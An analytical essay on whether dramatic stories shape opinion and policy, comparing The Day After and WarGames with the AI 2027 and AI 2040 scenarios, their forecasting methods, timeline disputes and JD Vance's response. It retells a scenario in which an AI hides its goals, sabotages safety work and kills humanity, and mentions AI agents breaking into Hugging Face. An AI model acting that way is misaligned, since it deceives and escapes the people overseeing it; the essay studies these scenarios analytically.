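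Schofield and Pavelchak found that people were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities after the film aired, and the increase was larger among viewers, even though they felt less able to make a difference. Fiske reports that some people did call an antinuclear telephone number or contact campaign groups, mainly to ask for information.

There is less evidence of political action. Overpeck writes that the White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls. But Fiske, citing earlier work by Schofield and Pavelchak, says there was no flood of calls or letters to the government or the media. Crossen and colleagues looked at communications to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new movement. The petition in the 2024 survey on AI and jobs showed a similar gap between intention and action.

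Fiske's explanation is that activists differ from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that citizens can help prevent it. Their opinions are only somewhat stronger than average. The film briefly made the public think about nuclear war often, but it gave viewers no reason to believe that their own efforts would work. She advised campaigners to pair frightening messages with actions that ordinary people could take and would expect to be effective.

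### Whether the film moved Reagan

A film can also matter by reaching one powerful person. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) credits the events of autumn 1983, including Reagan's viewing of the film, with a stark reversal in his rhetoric and policy. In some versions of the story, he also wrote in his diary that the film had changed his mind about nuclear war.

The diary contains no such statement about the film. Reagan watched a tape of it at Camp David on October 10, almost six weeks before the broadcast. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day calls it "very effective" and says it "left me greatly depressed". He wrote that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. He later insisted on placing new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his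 foreign policy.

Reagan had also said much the same before the film existed. In April 1982 he said that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*. Two months earlier he had received his first full briefing on American nuclear war plans. The briefing papers predicted up to 80 million American losses from a Soviet attack, according to History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence, partly because he disliked relying on the threat of retaliation.

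Other events that autumn also gave Reagan reason to worry about an accidental war. In September, Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into restricted airspace. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials seem to have feared that it was cover for a real attack. Historians still argue about how close this came to war. On November 18 Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them it had no such intention. That day he also discussed new channels to Moscow with Shultz and attended another briefing on the nuclear war plan, which he found "most sobering". It is unclear how much he had heard by then about the Soviet reaction to Able Archer.

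Arms control also needed a willing Soviet government. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles to protest the American deployments, according to the notes to Reagan's diary. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill and died in February 1984, and his successor died 13 months later. The two countries did not sign a treaty to abolish those missiles until December 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race.

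The film may well have strengthened Reagan's horror of nuclear war, which could have influenced him in ways that left no record. But his existing views, the war scare and the change of Soviet leadership would explain the treaty even without the film.

### WarGames and a president's question

Another 1983 film, *WarGames*, has a better claim to have changed policy. In it, a teenager breaks into a military computer by telephone, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016), his history of cyber conflict. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on June 4. A few days later, in a meeting about missiles and arms talks, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem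 was much worse than the president thought.

Officials then spent more than a year on memos and studies. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications and gave the National Security Agency a leading role. Members of Congress objected to giving an intelligence agency so much influence over civilian systems. In 1987 Congress passed a law that moved responsibility for unclassified civilian computers to the National Bureau of Standards.

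*WarGames* prompted a question, which led to a review and then a signed order. No comparable chain exists for *The Day After*. But the expertise behind the review predated *WarGames*. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about computer break-ins like the one in the film in 1967, and he advised its screenwriters. Officials would probably have faced the problem before long without the film, because in the summer of 1983 the police caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had entered computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and elsewhere.

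Reagan's question was also unusually easy to act on. Vessey could find out within days whether outsiders could break into military computers, and the government could order its own agencies to fix the weakness. A president who asked whether people might lose control of a superintelligence would get conflicting answers from experts, and much of the remedy would depend on private companies and foreign governments.

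### How far the comparison with AI holds

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction do not mobilise the public, and they treat *The Day After* as a possible counterexample. They accept that the film affected opinion and policy on nuclear weapons, but say it could do so because nuclear war was not abstract in 1983. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and schoolchildren had seen the pictures. Millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Campaigners could therefore appeal to personal experience, which is not possible for AI takeover because nobody has lived through anything like it.

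This argument overstates the film's effect, since the surveys found no effect on policy attitudes. It probably also overstates what the audience remembered. The wartime bombing it refers to took place in Europe and Asia, and most Americans in 1983 were too young to remember the war. If the film was powerful because viewers remembered the war, older viewers should have responded most. Yet Fiske reports that the young and the politically inexperienced were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from it.

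Knowing about Hiroshima had not given most Americans a concrete idea of nuclear war. In the surveys Fiske reviewed, people saw it as a hypothetical event and described it mostly in abstract terms such as "utter destruction". They mentioned ruined buildings more than injured people, while survivors of Hiroshima spoke almost entirely of human misery. *The Day After* seems to have supplied some of the missing detail. A realistic film about losing control of a superintelligence might do the same, even though that has never happened.

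A study from around 1970 found a similar result for *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the actual bombings. The film made people more anxious and more aware of the issue but did not change their policy preferences.

Precedent does matter, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue, but perhaps for a different reason. Nobody in 1983 doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy a city. Hopkins warned conservatives not to waste time disputing how bad a nuclear war would be. Many people do doubt that AI could escape human control, so a film about it would have to convince them that the danger was possible before it could make them feel it. The breach of Hugging Face in 2026 has made part of that story easier to believe, though it was far from a catastrophe.

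Most Americans already supported a nuclear freeze before *The Day After* aired, just as most already supported regulating AI in 2023 surveys. Another frightening story is unlikely to add much to that support. To help campaigners, it would have to make people care more about the issue than about inflation or crime, or give them something to do that they believed would work, and *The Day After* did neither for long.

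## AI 2027: how the scenario was built and how likely a detailed story can be

*AI 2027*, which five writers published online on April 3, 2025, is the best-known attempt to make the loss of control of a superintelligence believable. It uses dates, charts and footnotes, and describes month by month how a company builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The detail helped the story reach a large audience, but it also made that exact story very unlikely to come true. Many people misunderstood what the writers were predicting.

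### The 2021 forecast and the team

The scenario grew out of *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, when he was at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk. The post was a history of the next five years in AI. Kokotajlo (2021) objected that authors usually write stories backwards, choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, while reality runs forwards. So he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued in the same way. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, and he told future critics to produce their own forecast from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

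Kokotajlo's earlier post aged well. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) credits it with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he had expected, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda failed to appear. Kokotajlo's post was still only one forecast, and it stopped before the period in which AI overtakes people.

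Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in 2024. He now leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting competition. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others, but he rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks the rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

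### How they wrote it

The team used Kokotajlo's method from 2021. They wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, informed the story, and more than 100 people gave feedback.

The AI 2027 team first finished the catastrophic ending, which they call "race". They then wrote a hopeful "slowdown" ending that branches off from the same events. This was harder because they had to rescue the characters from a situation that was already bad. When asked on AXRP why a forecast needed two endings, Lifland said the team wanted to show what success might look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They also tried to write an ending with a slowdown much longer than a few months, but could not find a version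 of world politics that made it seem realistic.

The team described their goal as predictive accuracy and said that neither ending was a recommendation. (Their 2026 sequel, *AI 2040*, is explicitly a proposal, as Rodriguez and Cox explain.)

### The plot

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In mid-2025 it and its rivals sell AI agents that can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks. OpenBrain concentrates on systems that help with AI research. By early 2026, its software progress is 1.5 times as fast with these systems as it would be with people alone.

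In early 2027 OpenBrain comes close to automating all of its programming. China is well behind, so it steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they are enough to run a copy. The theft puts China only a few months behind and intensifies the race. The US government becomes more involved in OpenBrain's work.

Over the rest of 2027, AI systems take over the research, and each generation is better than the last at building its successor. Their goals also drift from what the developers intended, and one model, Agent-4, hides the goals it has developed. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging the work meant to keep AI under control, and a departing employee leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to carry on.

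In the race ending, they carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and companies and government offices adopt the new system because it is so capable. In 2028 robots begin to build factories that make more robots. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate what looks like a peace deal and hand power to a joint system, but neither AI is loyal to people. In 2030 the AI releases a biological weapon. Lifland said the AI waits two years to be sure it can survive without human workers, and that it risks almost nothing by delaying.

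In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends a few months on a safer design. The characters are lucky that it works, because they have too little time to check it. OpenBrain's AI then makes a similar deal with China's AI, which is still disloyal.

### Why they chose to be concrete

Kokotajlo and his co-authors complained that claims about the future are often vague, which makes them hard to prove wrong. They wanted to be specific enough that people could check years later who had been right. They also thought that writing out a complete scenario would make them notice questions they had missed, much as the American military learns from simulating a war over Taiwan.

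Lifland told AXRP that another reason for writing a story was to reach more people. He said readers are more likely to finish a scenario than an abstract argument, and that a scenario makes the danger feel more real. He also hoped other people would publish rival scenarios, and the project offered prizes for good ones, but he was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

### The probability of one story and of its outcome

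If a story has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all six happen is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. A reader who finds each step convincing may well believe the whole story, even though at least one step probably won't happen.

*AI 2027* has many more than six steps, and some are much less likely than 80 percent. For example, the team had to give their AI a specific goal, and Lifland recalled that they thought the one they chose was perhaps 10 or 20 percent likely. Even if everything else in the story were certain, the story would be at most 20 percent likely. Lifland also thinks the chance is less than half that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, because it could keep people alive using few of its resources.

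But people could lose control of AI even if events differed from this plot. China might steal nothing, the AI might have a different goal, or another company might make the breakthrough in 2031. Suppose there are twenty mutually exclusive routes to the same outcome, each with a 2 percent chance. Their probabilities add up, so the outcome is 40 percent likely. A critic could be right that each story is far-fetched and still be wrong to dismiss the outcome.

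That sum can shrink quickly if the routes share a weak premise. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who compare AI to electricity, expect institutions to keep unproven systems away from important decisions. If they are right, all twenty routes become less likely, and at 0.1 percent each they would add up to only 2 percent. The overall danger therefore depends little on whether China steals the weights and far more on whether people can control a system more capable than themselves. The second ending does not protect the forecast against a shared error, because both endings follow the same plot until late 2027.

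Writers cannot make a long story realistic by choosing the most likely event at every point. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67 percent. A story made only of likely events would therefore have fewer surprises than a typical future. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few, though he recognises that every surprise gives critics something to mock.

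### Why detail can make a story more convincing

Extra detail can only lower a story's probability, but it can make the story seem more likely. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a set of events more probable than one of the events in it. Even professional forecasters are prone to it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in July 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations.

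The second combination includes the suspension, so it cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 percent for the combination and 0.14 percent for the suspension.

Each analyst saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted himself. The invasion presumably gave the second group a reason for the break that few in the first group had thought of. If so, the first group's estimate may have been too low, and a scenario could have improved it by describing a cause they had overlooked. Readers of *AI 2027* may likewise have good reason to raise their estimate of the chance of losing control of AI, but they would be wrong to become confident that this particular story will happen.

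Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, even when people learn nothing new about it. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), the psychologist John Carroll asked people shortly before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Carroll found a similar effect on predictions about a college football team. He attributed the result to the availability heuristic, since an event someone has just pictured comes to mind easily.

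Trying to imagine an event can make it seem less likely rather than more likely if the event is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and his colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. When its symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver, students who tried to imagine it rated themselves less likely to catch it than did students who only read about it. An abstract warning about superintelligence may have the same problem. A story with dates, a company, a theft and a vote is much easier to picture, so it may persuade people partly for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

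### How people read the title

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks of its release, and its readers have included Vice President JD Vance. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also said the name led many people to focus on the date, more than the team had anticipated. Some took 2027 as the writers' firm prediction, and others were annoyed to learn it was not even their median estimate.

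When the scenario appeared, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, but they also thought it more likely than not that AGI would arrive later. Both can be true. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45 percent thinly over later years. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative probability passes 50 percent only in 2029, the median, and there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

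Astral Codex Ten had subtitled the launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but the title was easier to remember. In a note added to the scenario's introduction on November 22, 2025, the team wrote that they did not know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been their most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

The confusion continued after the team released a new forecasting model in December. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that *The Guardian* and several other newspapers had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a different statistic from the new model. Some had also attributed Lifland's results to Kokotajlo. The team admitted in the post that it had not displayed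 the comparable figures very prominently. Its choice of title for the scenario also seems partly to blame, since it features the year, one of the scenario's least certain details.

### The dispute over the timeline model

Alongside the story, the team published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than people. The most detailed criticism of the model was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, who argued that the scenario owed its reputation to a compelling story combined with research that only looked rigorous.

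The model relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long a task takes people and checks whether AI can do it. A system with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. METR found that these time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in the most recent year.

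The team gave roughly 40 percent probability to a curve that grows faster than exponentially. It starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. After *n* doublings, the elapsed time in months is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The total stays below 45 months for any *n*, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years from any starting point. Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a person ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. Reaching it would take about 73 months if every doubling took 4.5 months, but it takes about 37 on the team's curve. As a test, a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved only to 2035, and the most common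 date was still in 2026.

titotal also drew six curves that could arguably fit METR's data if their supporters were allowed to explain away awkward points. The table compares when each would reach Lifland's threshold and the much lower one of 1.5 months set by his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic.

| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
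| The team's faster-than-exponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, as in the whole record | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The long-term exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress soon levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The point was that the data could not choose between them, so the forecast depended on the choice of curve. titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the team's forecast did not come from their model.

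Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, agreed that the graph was misleading and promised corrections. They rejected the larger conclusion, arguing that forecasters have to use judgement where data are missing and that their model was still the best available. Their revised model, with medians of 2029 and 2030, still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Another commentary, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the challenge but argued that titotal had in places demanded too close a match with past data.

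titotal was right that the model offered little independent support for 2027. Lifland's account of the writing points the same way. The timeline forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning, he told AXRP, because moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The date in the story roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began. But weak support for a date does not make the date wrong, and later evidence brought the team back towards it.

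### Revisions in both directions

The team defines AGI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which many people would already call superintelligence. They use "superintelligence" only for a system whose lead over the best person is twice the best person's lead over the median person. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. Lifland's forecast changed partly because of corrections to the timeline model.

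Then their forecasts began to shorten. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount.

The largest change came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the use of AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of this had been under 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's model. All the forecasters now expected an AI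 that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Much of this depends on a single estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

### The scenario against events

The team have also graded their own scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The team had expected AI to score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were at most two months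 apart, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75 percent, meaning that 12 months of the story take 16 months in reality. An August review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put it at 70 to 90 percent. Some of that improvement may have come from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which had been among the worst misses. The team were also assessing their own predictions. Although the scenario overestimated the pace of progress, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months.

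The August reviewers judged the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of programming, very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority, but the reviewers saw no sign that this had happened. The scenario's most frightening steps, the secretly disloyal AI and the vote on whether to stop it, do not come until late 2027, so its record so far provides little evidence about them.

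The team's biggest measured error was predicting that AI would become more prominent among the public's concerns. The survey they had chosen to track this showed no increase by August 2026. They suspected the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed to them much more salient than it had been a year earlier.

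## What policymakers took from AI 2027

Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview, less than two months after *AI 2027* was released, that he had read it. People who follow AI policy disagree about what he took from it. Some believe he came away thinking a pause might be necessary, and others believe he read it as a warning about losing to China. His later statements give little sign that the scenario changed his policy. The scenario's writers moved from forecasting to advice, and one of them, Kokotajlo, asked a Senate subcommittee for two specific measures in September 2026.

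### What Vance said

Vance was the next guest after Kokotajlo on a podcast hosted by the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. According to Metacast's machine transcript, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat mentioned that his last guest had prophesied doom from AI. He then asked how much Vance worried about AI's downsides, "not even on the apocalyptic scale" but on the cultural one.

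Vance was relaxed about jobs. He said cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, and he thought AI might give truck drivers more sleep and higher wages. He worried more about teenagers who come to prefer chatbots to people, and about a world with "no cybersecurity" in which nobody's bank account is safe. He then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He did not name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

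Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and he mentioned the "arms race component". Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. "And then we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.?" he asked, in the edited transcript that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *AI #117*. He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Catholic Church would.

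When Douthat asked about AI that nobody controls, Vance said he feared AI controlled by China. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, it makes no difference which country is ahead, because neither country's AI is loyal to people. Vance had taken a similar view in Paris in 2025, when he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword and said both were "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty in the right ones (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). Someone who thinks of AI this way will mainly want his own side to control it.

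Douthat brought up the arms race himself, and a politician answering a hypothetical question on the spot may choose the safest reply. The exchange is therefore weak evidence of what Vance had learned from the scenario.

### How the remark spread

In July 2025, 80,000 Hours released *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), a video that retells *AI 2027*. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reported that the video had passed 10 million by March 2026, roughly ten times the number of people who visited the scenario's website in its first weeks. The comparison is rough, since one person can view a video several times and the average view lasted about ten minutes, less than a third of the video. One commenter on Chana and Aric's post launching the channel had already read the scenario and found the video more emotional. But the team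 had no measure of whether viewers acted differently afterwards.

Vance's remark became part of the publicity. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, which introduces the video, mentions Kokotajlo's appearance with Douthat and Vance's claim to have read the report. The video uses a clip of Vance within its first minute or so. In the transcript on Coconote, the narrator says that the world "sat up and listened", and Vance then says that he is worried about "this stuff" and has read the paper. In the interview, "this stuff" referred to chatbots, hacking and disrupted communications, but someone who saw only the clip would naturally assume he meant superintelligence.

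The press also repeated that Vance had read *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* still introduced the essay that way in July 2026, when Kokotajlo's group published its next scenario.

### The dispute over the race with China

The critic SE Gyges argued that readers generally took *AI 2027* as a cautionary tale about competition with China, whatever its writers intended. An arms race with a Chinese company drives most of the plot, and only the American AI ever becomes safe, so American victory and human survival start to look like the same goal. Gyges thought Vance's answer showed that the scenario had completely failed to make the White House take a pause seriously.

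Defenders replied that Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so they thought it remarkable that a vice president had treated a pause as conceivable at all. They took it as a sign that he had understood the danger. Thezvi also found the answer much better than expected and read it as an opening offer to accept a pause if one was needed and China paused too. That reading goes beyond what Vance said, because he raised the problem of China's response but never said what he would do if China agreed.

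The defenders are right that *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, did not give Vance the idea of a race. During his 2024 vice-presidential campaign, ChinaTalk described how he treated factory jobs and military strength as one national security problem. He had praised a law that subsidised American chipmaking as a way to "break our reliance on China". Before the inauguration in January 2025, the host of Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* complained that the incoming president and the leaders of the major AI companies were in effect declaring an arms race. In February, Vance represented the United States at a summit in Paris where scores of countries signed a declaration on AI. Fortune (2025) reported that China signed it and the United States did not.

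The scenario could still have strengthened a belief that Vance already held, and Gyges's criticism is harder to dismiss on this point. In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain can slow down for a few months because it is ahead of China. Thezvi, a sympathetic reader, drew that lesson and suggested that the United States might be able to pause alone from a strong enough position, "as we do in AI 2027". Some viewers of the video also disliked its emphasis on rivalry between the United States and China.

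In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo responded to a criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo thinks that Kokotajlo's group inadvertently reinforces a harmful story about a race with China, and that it should deny the premise, since a country that loses control of its AI has not won anything. Kokotajlo said the group wrote about a race because policymakers already thought in those terms and it wanted to start from their view, but he added that Ngo might be right.

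A third group of commentators thought both sides were making too much of one reader, Vance. His engagement with the scenario did not mean that officials were changing their priorities because of it. They argued that changing those priorities would require Kokotajlo or someone like him to meet the few hundred people who matter most, learn what constrains them, and offer draft laws or executive orders. He would also need answers for congressional staff who ask, for instance, why developers can't just program in the goals they want. This advice fits Kingdon's account of the policy agenda, in which attention achieves little unless a workable proposal is ready.

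Vance's later statements support this third view. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of rival companies agreed. Vance told reporters that Americans should not be scared. He acknowledged that AI had risks but found it strange that companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". A Chinese report, *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), adds that he insisted the United States must stay in the lead. By early October he was comparing the excitement over AI and the attempts to regulate it with governments' response to the pandemic, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026).

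Vance did return to one part of the 2025 interview, the discussion of the Church. After the pope published an encyclical on AI in May 2026, Vance said that "if we make it through this successfully", the moral leadership of the pope and the Church would be a large part of the reason, Zeale reported. The phrase suggests he thought the outcome was uncertain. He may have got that view from *AI 2027*, the pope or the news.

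Reagan's question about *WarGames* led to a signed directive. There is no public record of Vice President Vance asking his officials anything similar after reading *AI 2027*. The scenario gave a journalist an opening to ask him about a pause, and he answered, "I don't know". There is no good evidence that it influenced him beyond prompting that exchange, or that it made him keener on racing.

### AI 2040: a story with a recommendation

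*AI 2027* gave policymakers no plan to follow. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project tried to supply one with *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others. It is another year-by-year history, but it assumes that governments follow the authors' recommendations. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but governments delay it until 2040.

Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny". He told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI turn out not to work once someone writes out what would happen if a government carried them out. He took the idea from military planners. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese commanders rehearsed their attack in a war game, and the officer who played the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north. The commanders dismissed the result because they believed the Americans did not know they were coming, but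 the Americans did know and won the battle.

In *AI 2040*, AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans.

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races ahead as fast as possible | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months, while keeping its lead | No |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | No |
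| A | Develops AI slowly and in the open, with inspectors to check that China does the same | Yes |
| S | Shuts development down | Yes |

The AI 2027 team recommends Plan A, an agreement between two countries. Its main difficulty is that neither country trusts the other, so each needs a way to catch the other cheating. New AI chips would go only to data centres that both countries have agreed on. Some of these centres would serve customers, whose conversations with chatbots would stay as private as they are now. Slow connections between the chips there would make it very inefficient to train a new model. Research and training would happen in other centres, where inspectors from several countries would make sure that the operators record and publish everything they do. Outside scientists could then spot a dangerous experiment while it was under way. Companies in other countries could also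 copy the leaders' methods, which would make it harder for one company or government to gain control of all advanced AI.

The plan has a danger of its own. The world would keep building data centres during the slowdown, and if the deal collapsed, both countries could use them to race. Lawfare's host compared this to "dry tinder", a phrase he took from the researcher Tom Davidson. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much computing power makes AI research three times as fast, and that a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. In other words, speed grows with about the square root of computing power:

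research speed ∝ √(computing power)

Suppose it would take a year to get from fully automated research to superintelligence with the chips that exist when the deal begins. With a hundred times as many chips, it would take about five weeks.

The authors therefore want each country to be able to destroy the new data centres with a kill switch. In case the switches fail or someone tampers with them, Kokotajlo offered what he called a "very dumb" alternative, in which the United States would build its centres in Mongolia and China would build its centres in Canada. If war came, each side could easily seize the other's centres, so the owners would destroy them first. He thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres on the rival's own soil.

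Kokotajlo did not expect a warm reception. He told Axios that it was worth recommending a good policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". He put the chance of Plan A at 15 percent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he raised it to 18 percent and cut the chance of the all-out race in Plan D from 30 to 20 percent. He was also encouraged that about a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He did not credit his own scenario with either development. In September at the United Nations, Trump attacked international supervision, which made Plan A look less likely again.

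By August, Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in *AI 2040* until the United States and China make a deal. He now thought that Congress would probably have to act first, because voters were already demanding regulation and China would be more likely to agree to rules that the United States had adopted at home. As written, the story could encourage Vance's objection that America can do nothing until China moves.

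### Scenarios with several branches

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, took a different approach in *The future of AI*, which gives policymakers five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI automates its own research or progress levels off, and in whether one company or country dominates or several compete. Each starts with a list of its assumptions. They are meant to let officials test a policy against many futures before adopting it.

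In the scenario called "Plateau", progress slows in 2026, and a leading company bets everything on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and investors pull out, but cheap models that anyone can download remain useful to schools, doctors and small firms. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research group removes that model's safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use the altered model to attack companies and city governments.

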